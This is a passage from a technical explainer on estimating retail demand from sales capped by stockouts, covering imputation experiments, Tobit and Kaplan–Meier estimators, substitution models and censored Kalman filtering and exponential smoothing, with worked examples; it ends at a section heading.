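The last column correlates the share of time a product was out of stock with its recovered demand. Recorded sales give −0.57 because a product can't sell while it is out of stock. Wang and colleagues treat a value near zero as success, since recovered demand then no longer falls with stockouts. However, zero may be the wrong target. If surges in demand cause stockouts, as they argue, true demand should be higher when stockouts are longer, so the correlation should be positive and TimesNet's 0.07 could still be too low.

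The hidden-sales test also cannot measure the error on days when an unusual rush emptied the shelf, because it hides only sales from hours when the product was in stock.

### Forecasts trained on recovered demand

Wang and colleagues then summed the recovered hourly demand into daily totals and trained three methods to forecast the next seven days. The methods were an average of past days with similar promotions and weather, DLinear, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network that takes planned promotions and other known inputs. They trained each method on recorded sales and on demand recovered by four of the imputation models, and scored the forecasts only on periods without stockouts. The table gives the TFT's error, with the bias in brackets.

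| Products | Trained on recorded sales | Trained on TimesNet's fill | Trained on iTransformer's fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.75% (−7.37%) | 29.02% (+2.58%) | 29.26% (+0.57%) |
| Fast sellers | 27.95% (−11.46%) | 23.03% (+0.87%) | 23.66% (+0.87%) |
| Slow sellers | 37.04% (−1.72%) | 37.33% (+7.78%) | 37.04% (+0.17%) |

Forecasts improved most for fast-selling products. For these, all 12 combinations of forecasting method and fill had a lower error than the same method trained on recorded sales, by 1.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Training on recorded sales had made their forecasts 8–12% too low, and every fill removed most of that bias.

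The TFT and DLinear forecasts for slow sellers had little downward bias to remove. After filling, they were too high on average in 10 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 12.37% for DLinear with TimesNet's fill. The error fell in only five combinations, never by more than 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sparse and volatile sales of these products. Over-forecasting slow sellers leads to waste in a fresh food shop, so it may be better to fill the records of fast sellers only.

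Filling the gap mattered more than how accurately it was filled. ImputeFormer's estimates had an error eight points higher than TimesNet's in the recovery test, but the TFT forecasts trained on them were only half a point worse. Filling with DLinear gave three quarters of the improvement that TimesNet did. Part of the reason is probably that errors in single hours cancel when the hours are added up into daily totals.

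The small bias of +2.58% may come from scoring only stockout-free days, as Wang and colleagues did. Stockouts tend to fall on busy days, so a forecast that is unbiased over all days should be slightly too high on the days without them.

The comparison leaves out the option of masking the stockout hours. Its baseline trains on recorded sales, including the artificial zeros, so the experiment shows that filling beats leaving the zeros in, but not that it beats masking them. The data also cover only three months, so they provide little evidence about annual seasons, when a fill based on recent weeks is most likely to go wrong.

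### Later studies with the same data

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of fill in November 2026. They pretrained a network on five operational datasets and five simulators, which record demand missing from real logs, and kept FreshRetailNet-50K out of the pretraining. To fill a gap, their system starts from an estimate based on similar past days, finds labelled periods that the network represents similarly, and corrects the estimate with a small decision-tree model. The system had 3,000 labelled examples, all from stores outside the test. The researchers hid in-stock sales in gaps shaped like stockouts and measured an error of 41.70% for the similar-day estimate and 39.91% for the full system.

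The gain was consistent across three sets of gaps but modest. Zhang and colleagues tested an untrained network on their other two tasks but not on this one, so the improvement could come from the decision-tree correction instead of the pretraining. Their errors are not comparable with TimesNet's 27.62%, because the gaps, stores and amount of training data differ.

Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*, used SAITS, the least accurate model in the recovery test above, to fill gaps in a different retailer's records. This improved neural forecasts of aggregated sales, but decision-tree models were still more accurate.

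Researchers who reuse FreshRetailNet have to choose which values to treat as ground truth. *TemporalBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting by language-model agents, tests forecasts of the next 112 values of censored sales. It would therefore penalize a forecast of true demand for every hour when customers wanted a product that was out of stock.

*Contextual Decision Making* (2026) makes the opposite choice with a longer sister dataset, FreshRetailNet-LT. It compares methods for setting daily orders of one product at up to 50 stores over 777 days, with stockouts in about 20% of the 38,850 store-days. TimesNet estimates demand during the stockout hours, and the paper uses the filled-in demand data both to train the ordering methods and to calculate the cost of their decisions. A generative method had the lowest cost with 50 stores, 9.2% below the best alternative, and a random forest had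 the lowest cost with one store. If TimesNet underestimates demand during rushes, a method that learns the same underestimate will score well, while one that orders enough for the real customers will be penalized for stock that the estimates count as left over.

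## What does a sold-out day reveal about demand?

On a sold-out day, at least as many people wanted the product as bought it, so the day's sales give a minimum for demand. Demand during a full outage has to be estimated entirely from other days.

### The censored likelihood

A bakery bakes 90 rolls every morning. Over ten days, it sells out on seven and sells 65, 79 and 85 rolls on the other three. Recorded sales average 85.9 rolls a day.

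Suppose daily demand follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The *likelihood* of a candidate pair is the probability it gives to the whole record, and it is a product with one factor per day. For a day with rolls left, demand is known exactly, so the factor is the density of the distribution at that day's sales. For a sold-out day, the factor is the probability that demand reached the stock:

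likelihood = product of f(sales) over ordinary days × product of P(D ≥ stock) over sold-out days.

With a standard deviation of 20, the three ordinary days are 5.8 times as probable under a mean of 86 as under a mean of 100. But demand reaches 90 on 42% of days if the mean is 86 and on 69% if it is 100, so the seven sell-outs are 32 times as probable under a mean of 100. Together, the ten days are about 5.6 times as probable under a mean of 100.

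*Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982), a survey of such methods, credits James Tobin with introducing them to economics in 1958. Tobin studied the spending of 735 American households on durable goods. Many had spent nothing, and a straight line fitted the data badly because spending cannot fall below zero. For each household that spent nothing, Tobin therefore used the probability that its desired spending was at or below zero. The same mathematics applies to a shop that sells out, except that its stock sets an upper limit on sales. Economists call the method the *Tobit model*, after Tobin and the related probit model.

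The mean in the formula can depend on weekday, price or weather, and sell-outs distort estimates of these effects too. Suppose hot days raise demand for cold drinks, but the kiosk always stocks the same number. Sales stop at the stock level on the hottest days, so an ordinary regression underestimates the effect of heat. Amemiya reports a result by Greene that, when the input is normally distributed, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the share of observations that did not hit the limit. If the kiosk sells out on 40% of days and each extra degree adds five drinks to demand, the regression estimate is about three. Dividing the estimate by that share is a simple correction, but it is unsafe when the input has some other distribution. The censored likelihood does not need this correction.

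The bakery needs some days with rolls left over to estimate mean demand. If the rolls sold out every day in the record, the likelihood would keep rising as the mean grew, and no finite estimate would exist.

### Expected demand above the limit

The likelihood implies a way to fill in the sold-out days. If demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the shop sells out at c, then

expected demand = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − μ)/σ,

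where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below z. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a sell-out at 90, z is −0.5. The density there is 0.352 and the probability of a higher value is 0.691, so expected demand is 100 + 20 × 0.509, or about 110.

The fill depends on the mean, which in turn depends on the fill. The *expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm* therefore starts from any guess of the mean, fills the sold-out days with their expected demand, computes a new mean from the filled record, and repeats both steps. Here are the steps for the bakery, starting from the raw average and keeping the standard deviation at 20.

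| Pass | Mean at the start | Fill for each sold-out day | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9 | 104.6 | 96.1 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 108.4 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 109.6 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 110.0 | 99.9 |
| Final | 100.0 | 110.2 | 100.0 |

The final mean also has the highest likelihood. One pass makes most of the correction but leaves the mean four rolls too low.

The standard deviation is usually unknown too. Demand on a sold-out day averages 110, with a standard deviation of 14 around that figure. When the EM algorithm re-estimates the overall standard deviation, it adds this variance for every filled-in day. Amemiya gives the formula. The bakery's estimates then settle at a mean of 99.9 and a standard deviation of 19.8. If the forecaster instead treats the filled-in values as observed demand, the estimated standard deviation is too small. That lowers the next round of filled-in values, which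 lowers the mean and standard deviation again, until they settle at 94 and 12.4.

A bakery that wants a service level of 95% would stock about 132 rolls using the correct estimates, but only 114 using the shortcut. If true demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 114 rolls would cover demand on only 76% of days.

### Demand that is not normal

The bakery has never sold more than 90 rolls in a day, so its estimate of demand above 90 comes from the shape of the normal curve. Demand could behave in exactly the same way below 90 but have a long upper tail, perhaps because of occasional catering orders, so that sold-out days average 130 rolls instead of 110. Average demand would then be about 114. The sales log would be the same in both cases, and the bakery could tell them apart only by stocking more than 90 rolls on some days.

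Amemiya explains that the Tobit estimate still approaches the truth as the record grows if one day's demand resembles the next day's, but not if demand isn't normally distributed or if its variance changes from day to day and the model ignores this. Ordinary regression estimates generally still approach the truth in all three cases. Shops should expect both non-normal demand and changing variance. Demand for slow sellers is lopsided because it can't go below zero, and weekend demand usually varies more than weekday demand. A forecaster can replace the normal distribution with one for counts, such as the Poisson, and let the variance differ by day of the week, but the shape of the distribution above the highest stock level remains an assumption.

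### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

If the stock level varied, the forecaster can estimate part of the demand distribution without assuming its shape. One way is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, also called the product-limit estimator. It comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, so their survival times are known only to exceed the time they were followed. In demand forecasting, units sold take the place of time.

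Suppose a shop has ten days of sales records for one kind of cake. On six days it had stock left over, having sold 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cakes. On the other four it sold out after selling 3, 4, 4 and 5, and turned away at least one customer each time. The estimator goes through the demand levels one unit at a time. At each level, it counts the days on which demand is known to have been at least that high, then calculates the share of those days on which demand was higher.

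| Demand level | Days known to have reached it | Days that stopped exactly there | Share that went higher | Probability that demand exceeds this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the share in its own row. The day that sold out at 3 is one of the nine days at level 3, because its demand was at least 3, and it counts as going higher. Later rows leave it out because we don't know whether its demand reached 5 or 6, so the number of days falls from nine to six between levels 3 and 4, although only two days stopped at 3.

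Average demand is the sum of the probabilities that demand exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 4.57 cakes a day. The raw average of sales is 3.90, or 3.83 without the four sold-out days.

Another way to reach the same figures is to give each day a weight of one tenth, then move the weight of each sold-out day to the days with higher readings. The tenth from the day that sold out at 3 is split equally among the six days above it. The weight of the two days that sold out at 4, including what they received, is then split equally among the three days above them, and so on. The single day with six sales ends up with 39% of the weight. The upper end of the estimate therefore depends heavily on one day, which is typical of these estimates.

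The estimates matter most when choosing how much to stock. Sales were five or fewer on nine of the ten days, so based on the raw log, five cakes would cover demand 90% of the time. The estimated figure is 61%.

If the shop doesn't know whether it turned anyone away, the fourth cake on a day with four in stock may have gone to the last customer who wanted one. The shop knows only that demand was at least four, not that it was more than four, so a sold-out day no longer helps to estimate how often demand exceeds that day's stock. The numbers of days that count at levels 2 to 6 are then 10, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and estimated average demand is 4.33. The missing information changes the estimate by a quarter of a cake, which would hardly matter for a product that sells hundreds. *Discrete-item inventory control involving unknown censored demand and convex inventory costs* (2023) treats knowing whether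 customers were turned away as a critical issue for goods sold in whole units.

The estimator can't show how demand is distributed above the highest stock level. If the day with six sales had also been a sell-out, the table would end with a 39% probability of demand above six, and we could only say that average demand is at least 4.96. A shop could still read off the stock needed for a 60% service level, but not for 95%. This is usual for the products in *Estimating the demand distributions of single-period items having frequent stockouts* (1996). They sell out in most periods, so a large upper part of the demand distribution never appears in the record.

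The method has a solid theoretical basis within its range. Huh, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, used it to set stock repeatedly from censored sales, and proved that for demand in whole units the chosen levels converge to the best ones. But the estimator assumes that a day's stock is unrelated to its demand, which is false when a manager stocks more for days they expect to be busy.

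### Why dropping sold-out days does worst

If we keep only the days on which demand is known exactly, a day's chance of being included depends on its demand. With a fixed stock of 90, every remaining day has demand below 90, however busy the street is.

The bakery's daily demand has a mean of 100 rolls and a standard deviation of 20. In the long run, its sales average 77 on days with rolls left over and 86 across all days, with each sold-out day counted as 90. Both averages are too low, and more data won't correct them. Including the sold-out days brings the average closer to the true mean but can never raise it above that mean, because recorded sales never exceed demand.

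Dropping sold-out days is sometimes better than keeping them. Suppose a supplier sends the bakery only 60 rolls on half of all days, at random, and plenty on the rest. Nearly all the short days sell out. The raw average is 80, since half the readings are stuck at 60. After dropping the sold-out days, the average is 99, close to true average demand. If the supplier sends nothing at all on some random days, the forecaster can mark those days as missing. Dropping distorts the average only a little when stock was short for reasons unrelated to demand, but a lot when a rush of customers emptied a normal shelf, which is the common case in shops.

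In Conlon and Mortimer's vending machine data, a product ran out partway through about 17% of the four-hour periods between stock readings. They fitted models of customers' choices in three ways. The first assumed that every product was available throughout, the second left out the periods with a sell-out partway through, and the third kept those periods and used the EM algorithm to estimate which sales came before the sell-out and which came after. They then predicted a week's sales for a fully stocked machine with 35 products and 4,500 passing customers.

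| Periods with a sell-out partway | Predicted weekly sales | Customers who buy something else if their first choice is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as fully stocked | 245 | 30–35% |
| Left out | 229 | 3–9% |
| Corrected with the EM algorithm | 250 | 25–36% |

Nobody knows true demand at these machines, so the third row is an estimate too. But the second row is hard to believe, partly because one of its fitted parameters was inconsistent with customers choosing what they like best. The small gap between 245 and 250 is also misleading, because the uncorrected model underestimated products that often ran out and overestimated some of those that people bought instead, and these errors partly cancel out. When Conlon and Mortimer simulated a machine without its two best sellers in each category, the corrected model put the lost profit 8–12% higher overall. In one version, the loss from missing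 crisps was $10.32 instead of $2.41.

### The time of the sell-out

Selling out at ten in the morning is stronger evidence of high demand than selling out five minutes before closing, but the daily sales total is the same in both cases if the opening stock was the same. Most tills record the time of each sale, so the time of the last sale on a sold-out day shows when the shelf emptied.

Take a kiosk that is open 12 hours a day and sells umbrellas over three days:

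| Day | Stock | Sales | Hours in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | | 62 | 26 |

The kiosk sold 62 umbrellas in three days, a raw average of 20.7 a day. It had stock for 26 hours, so it sold 2.38 an hour while stocked, or 28.6 over a 12-hour day.

Dividing total sales by total hours in stock gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of hourly demand if customers arrive at random at a steady rate r per hour (a *Poisson process*). The likelihood of selling 26 in 12 hours is then proportional to r²⁶ × e^(−12r), and the likelihood that the 20th sale comes after exactly 8 hours is proportional to r²⁰ × e^(−8r). Multiplying the likelihoods for the three days gives r⁶² × e^(−26r), which is highest at r = 62/26. When the rate is steady, the times of the other sales do not affect the estimate.

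Jain, Rudi and Wang (2015) proved in *Demand Estimation and Ordering Under Censoring* that for Poisson demand, and for normal demand with an unknown mean, the time of the sell-out gives as much information about demand as all the times of sale. A retailer who knows only that stock ran out earns less than one who can see all demand, and in their simulations, knowing the times of sale closed 76.1% of that gap on average. For the kiosk, the censored likelihood without the times gives an estimate of 26.9 a day. This is far better than 20.7, but it depends almost entirely on the first day, because a stock of 20 or 16 would be likely to sell out at any plausible rate.

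Scaling up sales by hours in stock can mislead because it assumes that demand is steady through the day. Suppose a bakery usually makes 60% of its sales in the first four of its 12 hours, and one day it sells out after four hours, having sold 30 rolls. Scaling by hours gives an estimate of 90 rolls for the day, but dividing by the usual share of sales gives 30/0.6, or 50. It is therefore better to divide sales by the share of a normal day's demand that falls in the hours in stock. That share has to come from days when stock lasted all day, which may be quieter than other days and may follow a different hourly pattern.

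The method also has a small upward bias, because a sold-out day always ends with a sale. If a shop estimates its sales rate from one day on which 20 units sold out, the estimate is 5% too high on average, and counting 19 sales instead of 20 removes the error. With 62 sales over three days, the bias is negligible. Sell-outs also bias models of how customers choose between products. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* cites a 2026 proof by Liu, Rusmevichientong and Wang that this happens even when every choice is recorded, and that leaving out the purchases that empty a shelf corrects the bias.

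### Substitution between products

The discussion so far has treated each product separately. If the log shows when each product was available, the forecaster can also estimate how many customers switch to another product when their first choice runs out.

Suppose a machine sells cola and lemonade, and the log covers 120 hours. In the 100 hours when both are available, it sells 200 colas and 100 lemonades. In the other 20 hours, cola is sold out and it sells 30 lemonades. Lemonade sales rise from 1 an hour to 1.5 when cola is out. The extra 0.5 an hour comes from customers who wanted cola. Cola demand is 2 an hour, so a quarter of those customers switch to lemonade. Dividing total sales by all 120 hours gives 1.67 colas an hour, which is 17% too low, and 1.08 lemonades an hour, which is 8% too high even though lemonade never ran out.

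This is essentially the model in *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998). Each product sells at a constant average rate while everything is in stock. Once something runs out, the remaining products sell at new rates that are at least as high as before. When the sell-out times are recorded, the best estimates are simple, as in the example.

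In 1998 the operators of drinks machines usually knew only what was in the machine at each visit. The researchers therefore treated the sell-out time as a missing value and used the EM algorithm. Suppose a machine holds 30 colas at the start of a 24-hour period and none at the end, and sells 28 lemonades in that time. At the current estimate of 2 colas an hour, the colas would last about 15 hours. The model expects 15 lemonade sales in the 15 hours with cola in stock and 13.5 in the 9 hours without it, so the 28 actual sales are split in that proportion, into 14.7 and 13.3. The forecaster adds these figures to the totals for each situation, computes new rates, and repeats the process until the rates settle. The full method averages over all the possible sell-out times instead of using a single one.

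Separate rates are hard to estimate because six brands can be in or out of stock in 64 combinations, and each combination with something left to sell has its own rates. The 1998 study had too little data to estimate them all, even after pooling several machines, so it had to restrict how customers could switch. Conlon and Mortimer also point out that a model with separate rates cannot predict sales for a combination that never occurred.

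They used choice models instead, the simplest of which is the *multinomial logit*. It gives each product one number, its attraction, and gives leaving without a purchase an attraction of 1. A customer picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total attraction. If cola has 2 and lemonade 1, half the customers buy cola, a quarter buy lemonade and a quarter leave. When cola runs out, only lemonade and leaving remain, and each gets half. The model needs only one number per product to cover any combination of products in stock.

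Under this model, customers always spread themselves over the remaining options in proportion to how attractive each one is. If cola runs out, sales of another cola and sales of peanuts would rise by the same percentage, which is unlikely. Conlon and Mortimer used richer versions of the model that allow closer substitution within a category, such as chocolate, or between products with similar sugar, salt and fat.

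These methods all assume that customers before and after a sell-out have the same tastes. If cola sells out at five, just as office workers leave and students arrive, a jump in lemonade sales may reflect the students' tastes rather than the missing cola. The methods also leave out customers who wait for the refill, so a forecaster would have to account for them separately.

### An exact likelihood for thousands of products

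With periodic records, demand was hard to estimate because the purchases could have happened in so many different sequences. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, an October 2026 paper, gives an example with three products, stocks of 2, 3 and 2, and eight customers, who buy 2, 1 and 2 units while three leave without buying. These choices could have happened in 1,680 sequences, which are not equally probable because a product that sells out early changes what later customers choose. The 1998 method could handle two sell-outs per period, and a later version by Conlon and Mortimer could handle three. A Bayesian method that randomly samples whole purchase histories took two and a half to ten minutes with only ten products. A faster method, which samples only the order in which products sell out, took less than a minute with ten products but could not finish tests with 500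 or more within ten minutes.

The 2026 method finds the likelihood for the logit model without listing the histories. In an equivalent version of the model, each product has its own clock, which rings at random at a rate equal to the product's attraction, and one more clock represents leaving. Each ring is the next customer's choice, except that rings for a sold-out product don't count. The sequence of choices has exactly the same probabilities as in the logit model, because removing one clock leaves the relative rates of the others unchanged.

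Because the clocks are independent, the probability of the recorded sales at any fixed time t is one factor for each clock, multiplied together. A product with attraction θ that still has stock contributes the Poisson probability of exactly its sales, with average θt. A sold-out product contributes the probability of at least its stock. The Tobit model splits ordinary and sold-out days in the same way. Because t is imaginary, the method integrates over all its possible values and multiplies the result by the total attraction of the options that remain. This takes a single integral however many products there are.

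The smallest possible case shows that it works. A machine has one unit of one product with attraction 1, and two customers come. The first buys with probability 1/2. If not, the second buys with probability 1/2. The unit therefore sells with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In the clock version, one customer leaves and at least one unit sells, so the integral over t is

∫ t e^(−t) × (1 − e^(−t)) dt = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

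The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of products and periods. On one graphics processor, the method took 285 seconds to estimate demand for 2,000 products from 2,000 periods when a quarter of the product records ended in a sell-out, and 566 seconds when half did. When the number of customers was known, it took 49 and 67 seconds, respectively.

In the same paper's simulations, with 10 to 100 products and known customer numbers, treating every product as available typically gave errors in the attractions of 13–14% when a quarter of the records were sold out and 26–30% when half were. More data barely reduced these errors. The exact method's errors were 3–6% and fell as the record grew.

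The results were much worse when the number of customers was unknown. Until something sells out, many customers with little interest produce the same sales as fewer customers with more interest, and with a single product the two cases can't be told apart even after a sell-out. With ten products, 200 periods and a quarter of the records sold out, the exact method's typical error was 39%, compared with 6% when it was given the customer counts. The crude method, which ignores sell-outs, had an error of 15% when given the true average number of customers. With 2,000 products and 2,000 periods, the exact method's error was only 2–3% without any counts. A small shop may therefore gain more from counting people at the door than from a better algorithm.

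These simulated customers all followed the logit model, so the tests measure how well the method recovers the model when its assumptions hold. They don't show how it would do with real customers, who are more likely to replace one cola with another than with peanuts. The method also needs correct stock counts at the start and end of each period, which many shops lack. *Demand Modeling in the Presence of Unobserved Lost Sales* instead estimates customer numbers and choices together as one optimisation problem. This gives a guaranteed limit on how far the answer can be from the best possible fit, which methods that search from several starting points do not provide.

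## How are forecasting models fitted to sales capped by stock?

The censored likelihood gives one average for a whole record, as if average demand were the same every day. A forecast for next week also depends on the current level of demand, whether it is rising, and how it differs between weekdays. The model has to use each sold-out day to update its estimates of all three.

Suppose a shop uses the additive Holt-Winters method, in which the forecast is the sum of a level, a trend and an effect for the weekday. On Friday evening the level is 100, the trend is +1 a day and Saturday's effect is +40, so the forecast for Saturday is 141. The typical forecast error is 10 units. On Saturday the shop has only 131 units and sells them all. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, write the updates as

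new level = old level + old trend + α × error,

new trend = old trend + β × error,

new Saturday effect = old Saturday effect + γ × error.

Suppose the weights for the level, trend and Saturday effect are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. A program that treats sales as demand records an error of −10. The level becomes 98, the trend 0 and the Saturday effect 37, so the forecast for the next Saturday is 135, which is 13 units lower than it would have been with no error. Yet the sell-out showed only that demand was at least 131, an outcome to which the model had already assigned a probability of 84%.

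Marking the day as missing keeps the forecast for next Saturday at 148. But under this model, demand known to be at least 131 averages about 144, so the error should be +2.9, which raises the forecast to 152. All three updates use this error, so fitting the model means finding it for each sold-out day.

### The Tobit Kalman filter

In 1994, Steven Nahmias proposed a correction to exponential smoothing for sold-out days. According to Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2022), in *Demand forecasting under lost-sales stock policies with Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, the correction needs strong assumptions and a constant stock limit, and it works reasonably well only when that limit is above average demand. They prefer the *Tobit Kalman filter*, which Bethany Allik developed in a 2014 dissertation and which allows the limit to change every day. Trapero, Holgado de Frutos and Pedregal (2024), in *Demand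 forecasting under lost sales stock policies*, were to their knowledge the first to use the filter for demand in supply chains. They reported significant advantages over an earlier smoothing correction, on simulated demand and in a case study.

The filter compares recorded sales with their expected value given the stock. In the running example, the level is 100, its variance is 30, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 10. The shop has 95 units and sells out.

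1. The filter calculates the probability that stock will last the day. Demand stays below 95 on 31% of days.
2. It calculates expected sales. Demand averages 88.6 on the days when stock lasts, and sales are 95 on the rest, so expected sales are 0.31 × 88.6 + 0.69 × 95 = 93.0.
3. It subtracts expected from recorded sales, which gives 95 − 93.0 = +2.0.
4. It multiplies the difference by a weight, here 0.31, and adds the result to the level, which becomes 100.6.

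In symbols, let L be the level, C the stock, S the recorded sales and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error. Let z = (C − L)/σ, let p be the probability that demand stays below C, and let m = φ(z)/p. Then

expected sales = p × (L − σ × m) + (1 − p) × C,

new level = L + K × (S − expected sales).

The 2022 presentation by Pedregal and colleagues uses the weight K = pV / (p²V + R), where V is the variance of the level and R = σ² × (1 − z × m − m²) is the variance of demand on days when stock lasts. When stock is plentiful, expected sales are close to the level, as in the ordinary Kalman filter, but the weight becomes V / (V + σ²). Since σ² already includes V, the denominator counts V twice, and the weight in the running example is 0.23 instead of the ordinary 0.30.

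If the estimated level is right, the differences average zero, because the many small rises after sell-outs balance the fewer, larger falls after ordinary days, so the estimate doesn't drift systematically. Ordinary smoothing would settle at 93, the average of recorded sales.

The filter is still only an approximation. Loumponias and Tsaklidis (2020), in *Kalman Filtering With Censored Measurements*, point out that it always moves the level in proportion to the difference and does not use the exact variance of the capped readings. They replace its update with the average level given that demand was at least C:

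new level = L + (V/σ) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

On days with stock left, demand is known exactly, so their method uses the ordinary update. The table compares the treatments after each of two possible days, both with a stock of 95.

| Treatment | Level after selling all 95 | Level after selling 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales read as demand | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Sold-out day marked as missing | 100.0 | 97.0 |
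| Tobit Kalman filter | 100.6 | 99.1 |
| Loumponias and Tsaklidis' update | 101.5 | 97.0 |

The Tobit Kalman filter reacts too little in both columns. Counting V only once in its weight would give 100.8 and 98.7, which is still too little. The second column is odder because the shop had stock left, yet the filter still gives too little weight to a valid reading of 90.

Loumponias and Tsaklidis tested the filters on 100 simulations of an oscillating signal that sensors could record only between −0.5 and 0.5. The average error was 2.03 for the ordinary Kalman filter, 0.44 for the Tobit version and 0.37 for theirs, so most of the gain comes from allowing for the cap. Their method is also approximate, because it treats the level as normally distributed, which is no longer exact after a sell-out. In their checks, this approximation was acceptable when the correlation between the level and the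 reading was at most 0.75. The correlation in the running example is 0.55.

A sold-out day reduces uncertainty about the level, but less than an exact reading does. The level's variance falls from 30 to 21 after an exact reading and to about 25 after a sell-out, and it stays at 30 after a missing day.

Even an exact update raises the estimated demand level slowly after sell-outs. If demand jumps to 130 while the stock stays at 95, the shop sells out every day. With a fixed smoothing weight of 0.3, five sell-outs raise the level from 100 to about 106. The modelled probability of a sell-out is then already 86%, so each further one raises the level only slightly. Ordinary smoothing would be further off, at 96, but only a larger delivery can show how far demand has moved.

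### Tobit exponential smoothing

Much business software has exponential smoothing but no Kalman filter. Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024), in *Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning*, therefore built the same correction into exponential smoothing. For simple smoothing, the update is

new level = old level + α × k × (recorded sales − expected sales),

with expected sales as before and k = p / (1 − z × m − m²). In the running example k is 0.31/0.27, or about 1.15, so the sell-out raises the level to 100 + 0.3 × 1.15 × 2.0 = 100.7. Models with a trend and weekday effects use the same formula with one smoothing weight for each component.

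This update also reacts too little. Selling 90 of 95 units lowers the level only to 99.0, but the model treats demand as known exactly on such a day, so the ordinary update to 97 would be correct. After a sell-out, part of the problem is that the derivation sets the variance of recorded sales (17 in this example) equal to the variance on days with stock left (27).

The method chooses the smoothing weights, the spread σ and the starting level by maximising a censored likelihood. This likelihood has the same two kinds of factor as the bakery's, but each day's forecast replaces the fixed mean. The starting level needs care when the record begins with sell-outs. The probability of a sell-out depends on the level, so the usual method of starting from an arbitrary level and letting the data correct it gives unrealistic probabilities. Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado produced free code for R, Python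 and Matlab in a library called UComp, which also chooses automatically between models with and without trend or season.

Pedregal and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. They capped the sales, fitted both versions, and forecast ten periods ahead.

| Cap on sales | Days at the cap | Bias, ordinary | Bias, Tobit | Error in estimated spread, ordinary | Error in estimated spread, Tobit |
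|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16% | −1.6 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50% | −7.9 | 0.0 | −8.3 | −0.1 |
| 90 | 69% | −13.9 | −0.1 | −11.8 | −0.1 |

When sales are capped at 90, ordinary smoothing forecasts 86, the average of recorded sales. Its understated spread is as harmful as its low forecast. The estimated standard deviation is 8 instead of 20, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about 70 to 102 and contains less than half of actual demand. The typical forecast error rises from 19.6 without a cap to 23.8, while the Tobit version's error stays at 19.6 with every cap.

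The Tobit version could hardly have failed this test, because the simulated demand was normal, as the model assumes. With a cap of 90, the model infers the upper 69% of the distribution from that shape, so a longer upper tail would make the forecast too low, as in the bakery example. Average demand was also constant, so the best smoothing weight is close to zero and the level hardly needs updating. The simulation is therefore good evidence for the likelihood but provides little evidence about the update formula.

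Two examples use real data. The first uses the monthly number of US airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, which has a strong trend and seasonal pattern. Pedregal and colleagues capped the figures from 1956 onward at an artificial limit that rose over time. Holt-Winters forecasts from the capped figures were far too low, while the Tobit forecasts followed the actual numbers much better. The second uses M5 sales, with each forecast setting the next day's stock, and the Tobit version was again more accurate. That series was the total for a department across one state, and such totals are usually closer to a normal distribution than the sales of one slow-moving product.

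All these models also treat each series separately, so selling out of cola doesn't change the lemonade model. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) combines the Tobit likelihood with a network of similar products, through which unmet demand for one product spreads to others.

### Hourly sales and a daily stock limit

When a shop restocks every morning, the stock caps its total sales for the day, but its till records sales by the hour. A daily model fitted only to the total ignores when the shop sold out, and an hourly model that counts the hours after the sell-out as zeros underestimates afternoon demand.

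Pedregal and Trapero solve this by adding to the model a running total of demand since opening. The total resets to zero each morning, and the stock limit applies to it instead of to a single hour's sales. Suppose the shop opens for 12 hours with 95 units and sells the last one in the eighth hour. The running total is exact for the first seven hours. From the eighth hour on, the record shows only that the total is at least 95. The model then updates its hourly pattern from the exact hours and forecasts the next day's demand as the sum of 12 hourly forecasts.

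In a simulated year used to compare three models, each model's forecast set the next day's stock. A target service level of 80% caused many sell-outs, and a target of 99% caused very few.

| Model | Typical error, 80% target | Bias, 80% target | Typical error, 99% target | Bias, 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily smoothing | 25.0 | −12.0 | 10.2 | −1.6 |
| Daily Tobit smoothing | 10.9 | −1.8 | 10.1 | −1.4 |
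| Hourly Tobit smoothing | 3.9 | −0.3 | 3.8 | −0.3 |

In the columns for the 99% target, where almost nothing sells out, the two daily models are equally accurate, so the daily Tobit model's large advantage at 80% is due to its handling of capped sales. The hourly model's error is well under half of the others' even at 99%, so most of its further gain must come from having finer data. Real shops may gain less, since this hourly demand was simulated from the same kind of model, with normal errors, which are impossible for a product that sells two units an hour.

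### Censored quantile loss

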